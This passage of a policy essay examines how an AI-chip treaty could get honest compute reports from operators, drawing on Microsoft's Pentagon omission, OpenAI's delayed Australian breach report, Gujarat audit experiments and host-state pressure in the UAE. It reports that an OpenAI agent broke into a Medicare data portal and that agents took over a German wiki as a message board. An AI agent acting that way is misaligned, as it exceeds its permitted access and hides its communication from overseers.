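Past reports to governments provide some evidence of how these companies behave. It helps to distinguish lies from omissions and late reports. If Microsoft knew it had 25,000 chips and reported 20,000, it would be lying. If it correctly reported 20,000 installed chips but left out 5,000 in a storeroom because the form did not ask about them, that would be an omission. If it reported all 25,000 six months after the deadline, the report would be late.

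The clearest omission concerns Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, revealed in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The department required anyone handling sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident, so Microsoft had "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, supervise the foreign engineers. The escorts often lacked the technical skill to understand what the engineers were doing.

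In February 2025 Microsoft sent the department a 125-page security plan. According to ProPublica, the plan said that screened staff would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access. It did not mention that some of these people were foreigners working in China, or that some of the escorts worked for a staffing company. The department's IT agency accepted the plan.

Microsoft says it disclosed the escort arrangement, and in a narrow sense it did. Nothing ProPublica quotes from the plan is clearly false, but the plan omitted the fact an official would most have wanted to know. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor" and also said Microsoft needed to admit the practice was wrong.

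After the story came out, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. The Pentagon sent the company a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. The Pentagon later changed its rules to allow only staff from "non-adversarial countries" and to require escorts with relevant technical skills.

The case is a poor sign for a treaty. The Pentagon was an important customer that could cancel contracts, and Microsoft still gave it an incomplete description. A treaty body would have less power over the company and less experience with its systems. The drafters would need to ask specific questions, such as how many chips were installed, in storage, under repair and in transit, and to require the operator to disclose anything else that would change the answer.

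### OpenAI's delay in Australia

OpenAI's failure in Australia was mainly one of timing. On 19 June 2026, one of its internal AI agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

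- **By 12 August,** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of past agent activity.
- **On 10 September,** 29 days later, OpenAI emailed a government address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- **On 11 September,** almost 36 hours after that, the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email.
- **On 19 September,** the prime minister's office heard about the breach.

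In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected, but had learned that sharing partial information was better.

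This explanation is plausible, but the delay was long by the standards of a code OpenAI had already signed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code did not apply to a report to Australia, and the breach might not have counted as serious under it.

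The email arrived 83 days after the breach, and a delay that long could defeat the purpose of a treaty report. In that time, 5,000 GB300s could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3,600 times the amount that would require advance approval under the MIRI draft. A treaty would therefore need to start the reporting deadline when the operator first suspects a problem, and let the operator correct the details later.

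OpenAI deserves some credit for sending the email. Information Age reported that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise. By the time of the hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI had been less open about another incident, in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The company did not disclose this for weeks, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The Next Web points out that the incident did not fit neatly into any category in the EU code. As with Microsoft's security plan, OpenAI had left out something the rules did not clearly ask for.

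### When companies report themselves

Microsoft has also reported bad news quickly. On 12 January 2024 it discovered that hackers linked to the Russian state had got into its corporate email, including some senior executives' accounts. It announced this a week later in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The disclosure was embarrassing, but Microsoft was the victim, and it is easier for a company to report an attack than its own violation of a rule.

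A case from April 2023 is closer to what a treaty would require. Microsoft agreed to pay the Commerce and Treasury departments about $3.3 million over software sales that broke export controls and sanctions, mostly to customers in Russia. The company had reported the violations itself, but only after the sales had gone on for years. According to the Treasury, resellers had not always given Microsoft full information about the final customers, and staff at its Russian subsidiary had used a false name to get one blacklisted customer past the company's checks.

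The maximum penalty in the Treasury's part of the case was about $400 million, and Microsoft paid far less partly because it disclosed the violations itself. A treaty could likewise set much smaller penalties for operators that report their own violations. But the discount should shrink the longer an operator waits to report. Otherwise, an operator could hide chips for a year, keep the rental income, and confess just before an inspection.

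None of these cases includes a proven lie by either company to a government about its own conduct, but the sample is biased because it excludes any lie that nobody discovered. The Pentagon omission is included because journalists exposed it, and the Medicare breach because OpenAI disclosed it.

### Auditors whom the operator pays

An outside auditor could test an operator's report. Microsoft hired one, a firm called Kratos, for its work for the Pentagon. Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, outside firms assess whether a company meets the security requirements. The government calls these firms independent, but the company under assessment chooses and pays them.

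Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that some of the engineers were foreign. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several approvals told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently denies" this and says an independent industry group has checked its impartiality.

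The problem may extend beyond one firm. ProPublica reported that two outside assessors had recommended another Microsoft cloud product, GCC High, and that FedRAMP approved it for sensitive government data despite years of concerns about its security. The security consultants that some chip licences require are in the same position as those assessors.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules already limited auditors to three years in a row at the same factory, and the regulator could ban an auditor for filing false reports.

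In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. They randomly assigned 233 to new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
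| Who paid | The factory, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 |
| Who re-checked | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20 percent of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

Under the old rules, the average price of an audit was well below the roughly $800 it would have cost to audit a typical textile factory properly. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

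The researchers found this out by having engineering colleges re-measure pollution at some of the factories under the old rules too. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7 percent of readings over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

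The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. In the year before the study, the regulator had punished violations by cutting off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the factories.

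The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors under them still reported 39 percent of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' measurements. The experiment also tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor who needed factories to hire it again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

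### Auditors for the Gulf

A treaty body could adapt this system for chip counts. It would charge every operator a fee, pay auditors from the pooled fees, and assign them to clusters by lottery. A second team would later re-count a sample of the racks without warning. Chips are easier to re-check than pollution, which changes from day to day. If an auditor counted 72 chips in a rack and the second team found 60 a week later, the operator's maintenance records should explain the difference.

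Finding independent firms would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Far fewer firms are likely to have the skills and clearances to audit a large AI cluster, and many of them probably do business with Microsoft or Oracle elsewhere. An auditor paid a fixed fee in Abu Dhabi might still be lenient to protect a consulting contract in Seattle. The treaty could bar auditors from working for an operator for several years after auditing it, although this would shrink the pool further.

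The re-checkers would need even more independence. In Gujarat, the colleges belonged to a separate class of auditor that could not audit the factories in the study, so they had no future business there to protect. For a cluster run by an American company, China might want to nominate some of the re-checkers. The UAE would have to admit them, and Microsoft would have to let Chinese specialists open its racks.

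Better auditing in Gujarat also did not measurably increase the share of factories that submitted an audit. In the first year, 70 percent of the factories under the new rules submitted one, compared with 74 percent under the old rules. In the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 percent. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Some of the missing factories had closed or said the rules did not apply to them. Others did not file, and auditors can correct only the reports they are asked to check.

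## How the host state could shape what operators report

Suppose Microsoft rents 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi to the Emirati military, and the UAE wants the company to leave them out of its report. The government has several ways to press the company, most of which are more likely to result in a blank in the report than a false number. The UAE might also have a good reason to ask, since Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf in 2026 and could use a list of others to choose its next targets.

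### What the UAE could threaten

State-controlled utilities supply Abu Dhabi's electricity, and the UAE authorities have shown that they can cut a data center's power. On 1 March 2026 something struck an Amazon data center in the UAE and started a fire, and the authorities eventually cut power to two clusters of Amazon's data centers, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE datacenter struck by 'objects'*. Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). The authorities had an obvious safety reason, and neither account suggests that they wanted anything from Amazon.

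Doing this to punish Microsoft would also cut off Emirati banks and ministries, and everyone would notice. A delay would be more practical. Microsoft nearly ran out of capacity in the UAE in 2025, so waiting six extra months for land or a grid connection would hurt the company, and the utility could blame a transformer shortage. Officials could also stall an operating permit without recording the reason.

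The host state could use visas to put pressure on individual employees. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, so many of the people who run a cluster there are probably foreigners who need a residence permit. If Microsoft's inventory manager insisted on listing the 5,000 chips, the UAE could decline to renew her permit. Microsoft could easily cope with losing her, but her successor might be less insistent.

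The UAE could use secrecy rules to limit what Microsoft reports without threatening the company. If it classified the hall, Microsoft's staff could break Emirati law by describing it. As a tenant, the government could get a similar result by writing confidentiality into its contract, or by hinting that it might move its business to G42.

Sheikh Tahnoun could use several of these methods at once. As national security adviser he can press for secrecy, and as chairman of G42 he controls Khazna, which is Microsoft's landlord, and one of Microsoft's competitors. If Khazna asked Microsoft to record a hall as "under maintenance", Microsoft might not know whether the request came from the landlord or the state.

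Bullying Microsoft would be risky for the UAE, which depends on American chips, because the company could complain to Washington. That protection would disappear if Washington also wanted to keep the chips secret. The UAE has carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran during the war and coordinated strikes with the United States and Israel, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. If the 5,000 chips helped to plan those strikes, Microsoft could not turn to Washington for help.

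### Why silence is easier to obtain than a lie

To report 20,000 chips in a building that holds 25,000, Microsoft's staff would have to alter the asset register and keep the altered figures consistent every month. Nvidia's invoices or a random check of the racks could still expose the false count, and the executive who signed the report might face prison.

The UAE could keep a hall out of Microsoft's report just by telling the company that the hall was secret. Microsoft could then truthfully report 20,000 chips "in the halls covered by this report". Nobody would need to falsify records, and the company's lawyers might well advise it to comply.

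Silence is also harder to detect, especially if the form requires only a total, because inspectors would then see no gap to ask about. If the form listed every hall and required an entry for each, they could ask about any left blank. The worst case is an order that also forbids the company to mention the order itself, because a company told to keep quiet would then file the same form as one with nothing more to report.

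### Britain's secret order to Apple

In January 2025 Britain's Home Secretary reportedly gave Apple an order of this kind, called a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out official surveillance requests. According to press reports, the notice required Apple to be able to decrypt its users' data for intelligence agencies, including the data of users outside Britain.

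Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires a company to comply with such a notice. Neither the company nor anyone working for its business may disclose the notice's "existence or contents" without the government's permission, and the government can go to court to enforce this.

The order stayed secret for only a few weeks. On 7 February The Washington Post reported it, citing among others a former White House security adviser. The Times then said that Home Office sources had confirmed the story. According to Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that she had not known about the matter before the press reports. Apparently neither Apple nor Britain, a close ally, had told her.

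Apple declined to comment to the Post and couldn't say what the government had demanded, but it could still describe its own products. That month it withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from Britain, so its customers could see that something had changed. It has also said that it "never built a backdoor or master key" to its products and never will, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

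When Apple challenged the government's powers before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the Home Office asked for a hearing that would not appear on the public list. The judges, Singh and Johnson, called this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. In April 2025 they also rejected the government's attempt to keep the parties' names secret.

Gabbard announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the later case. They also describe a letter in which two members of Congress wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but not to discuss the details with Congress.

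On 19 November 2026, about 22 months after the first reported order, the tribunal ruled that the parties may publicly confirm that Apple has received a notice. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), published by a barristers' chambers with members on both sides, the government had failed to show that confirmation would damage national security. The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised briefings to the press. It did not require the government to reveal every detail of the notice. The main hearing is due in 2027.

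The order concerned customers' data rather than a treaty report, but a state could easily write a similar one about a data hall. Such an order might stay secret for longer, because fewer people would need to know about it and customers would not notice a missing feature. Judges twice ruled against the government in Apple's case, and an operator in Abu Dhabi could hardly count on similar rulings.

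### What people and companies could disclose in wartime

During the Iranian attacks, the UAE restricted what people could publish. The Attorney General warned on 6 March 2026 that sharing footage of the attacks could be a crime, according to The National's *Public warned that taking or resharing footage of drone and missile incidents* (2026). Police in Abu Dhabi arrested 45 people over such videos. Fakti.bg's *UAE arrests for sharing videos of Iranian strikes* lists maximum penalties of two years in prison and a fine of 200,000 dirhams (about $54,500). Foreigners also face deportation.

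Officials said the restrictions were partly meant to prevent panic and misinformation. But Dubai police also told residents not to photograph or share information about important security sites, because even one photo could be useful to somebody, according to Tiền Phong's *UAE bắt giữ 45 người vì chia sẻ hình ảnh*. A foreign technician who described a damaged data hall online might reasonably have feared arrest.

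None of this was an order to a foreign technology company, and Amazon's behaviour suggests that operators still had some freedom. At first it said only that unidentified "objects" had hit its data center. By 3 March it had confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE sites, and described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). These accounts don't indicate that the UAE had asked for the vaguer wording, and Amazon may not have known at first what had happened.

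In September Amazon said publicly that it could not reactivate several of the damaged sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). This was embarrassing for a host that presents itself as a safe place for data. But Amazon's customers already knew that their services had stopped working, so the company's openness about the outage is weak evidence that the UAE would let it name a military tenant.

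### The host's reason for secrecy

Iran has repeatedly attacked data centers in the Gulf. In March, drones hit the two Amazon sites in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

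In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guard also published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology firms and G42. The Iranian video from April with a map of the Stargate UAE site carried the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to The Straits Times. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies.

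Because of these attacks, the UAE is considering spreading the later phases of its 5-gigawatt campus across the country. Reuters reported in September that the first phase would probably continue at the original site, with extra protection from air attack. Officials were considering building some data centers underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign, which was not final, also included interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

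Iran already seems to know where the first phase is, so leaving its address out of a declaration would do little to protect it. A declaration would be more useful to Iran if the UAE did spread the campus over, say, 50 sites. The declaration could show which five sites held half the chips, and details of the power supply could suggest where to aim.

Iran could also learn from regular reports how well an attack had worked. If a site's count fell from 20,000 chips in March to 12,000 in April, Iran would know roughly how many it had destroyed and how many were left. An automatic feed could show this within minutes.

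Iran might join the treaty and receive the reports directly, or obtain them from another member. The MIRI draft would send everything to China, which has long been the main buyer of Iran's oil. An Emirati official could reasonably worry that China would pass on coordinates, though the oil trade doesn't mean it would.

### Declaring a site without publishing it

The simplest answer is to restrict who can read the location. A few officials from each country might read the list in a guarded room at the treaty body, without taking copies, much as the IAEA can examine sensitive plant designs on Euratom's premises. This would make leaks less likely, but officials could easily memorise the coordinates.

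The UAE could instead keep each location secret until an inspection. It would give the treaty body a numbered list of sites, with the number of chips at each and a hash of the coordinates. If inspectors chose site 17, the UAE would reveal its coordinates and the inspectors would check them against the hash, so the UAE could not take them to a different building.

The UAE would have to add a long random number to each location before hashing it, and reveal the number with the coordinates. Otherwise, an ordinary computer could hash the coordinates of every ten-meter square in the country within minutes and find the ones that matched. The UAE covers about 84,000 square kilometers, or 840 million such squares.

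This method makes it harder to look for undeclared sites. If a Chinese satellite photographed a suspicious building in the mountains of Fujairah, China could not tell whether the building was already on the list. It could ask the UAE to prove that the building was one of the numbered sites, but it might then ask about every large building in the country. The treaty could limit China to, say, ten such questions a year.

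Inspections would also gradually reduce the secrecy. If inspectors visited five new sites a year, they would know all 50 after ten years. Sending figures to other governments a few months late would help with damage reports, as long as inspectors could still see the current ones.

Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement not to attack them. A similar agreement for Gulf data centers would require Iran to promise not to attack them, which seems unlikely while the fighting continues.

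The danger from Iran justifies keeping the clusters' locations from most governments, but not keeping the number of chips from inspectors, who could count them at a site identified only by number without publishing its address. The treaty should treat requests to withhold locations separately from requests to withhold chip counts, because a host that wanted to conceal an undercount would probably also cite national security.

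### Safeguards against pressure

Several safeguards could make an operator's report harder for the UAE to influence, though each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | What it would help prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily copies of records abroad, signed there | Later changes to the records, and threats to the signatory's visa | Chips that local staff never recorded |
| Automatic data feed to the treaty body | Pressure on the person who compiles the report | Chips outside the feed, or false readings from altered equipment |
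| Alarm when a feed stops | An unnoticed switch-off | A deliberate outage that looks like an ordinary fault |
| Separate declaration by the UAE | Operator errors that the UAE has not requested | An omission that both have agreed on |

An executive in Seattle could sign Microsoft's report without fear of deportation, but she would still rely on staff in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft's headquarters relied on local employees in the same way during its first Israeli review. The UAE could also forbid companies to send certain records abroad. A signatory in the United States would also be more exposed to American pressure, which China might consider worse.

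Automatic feeds would need rules for ordinary failures. If each of 50 sites lost its connection twice a year, the treaty body would receive 100 alarms a year and could hardly send inspectors every time. The equipment could store its readings during an outage and send them when the connection returned, so a broken cable would delay the data but leave no permanent gap.

If the readings themselves were missing, even a short gap could matter. In 24 hours, 5,000 GB300s could perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. That is 43 times the amount that needs advance approval under the MIRI draft, but less than half a percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the right response to an outage would depend on the treaty's limit.

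War would make the alarms much less useful. A feed from Amazon's damaged sites might have sent no data for months, for reasons everyone understood. An operator could also cheat by falsely reporting 5,000 chips destroyed after an attack, then moving them to a hidden site. Inspectors would have to examine the wreckage and match serial numbers where they could. Until then, they should count the chips as missing rather than destroyed.

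A parallel declaration by the host state gives little protection against that state's pressure on operators. If the UAE persuaded Microsoft to report 20,000 chips instead of 25,000, it would also declare 20,000, although it would then be answerable for the figure. Nvidia's sales records would be a better check, because Emirati officials have less influence over the people who keep them.

None of this deals directly with a secret order like the one to Apple. The treaty could require each operator to sign a monthly statement that no government had told it to leave anything out of its reports. If an operator stopped signing, inspectors would have a reason to visit. The UAE could order the operator to keep signing, but it would then be ordering the operator to lie rather than to stay silent. A British-style secrecy law might also treat a missing statement as an illegal disclosure.

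A stronger solution would be for the UAE to agree in the treaty that its secrecy laws do not apply to an operator's confidential reports to the treaty body. The UAE could break that promise, but a company under pressure would at least have a legal reason to refuse. The same clause should bind the United States, which can also order Microsoft to keep secrets.

### If G42 became American

Making G42 an American company would weaken one of these means of influence, but only if control of the company also changed. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of it, according to the Hindustan Times article. Sheikh Tahnoun might then lose his control over Microsoft's landlord, and American investigators could more easily demand G42's records. If G42 merely registered in an American state and kept its current owners, he would have nearly as much influence as before.

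EnterpriseAM raises a third possibility, in which a separate board under American control would run the most sensitive parts of G42. The effect on reporting would then depend on whether the board controlled the chip records and access to the buildings. G42 may not be restructured at all. June Park, a political economist who spoke to the outlet for *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the company's current access to chips without restructuring it.

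The UAE would still have influence over operators through its control of land, power, permits and visas. It could also still classify a hall or, as a tenant, ask for secrecy. Emirati secrecy rules would bind G42 whatever its nationality, just as Britain's bound Apple, an American company.

For China, having two American companies report could make matters worse. At present, the figures for Khazna's buildings come from G42, which is Emirati, and Microsoft, which is American, reports its own. The two companies are already close, but their governments could still disagree. If both companies were American, Washington could pressure both of them, and the UAE could still pressure their local staff.
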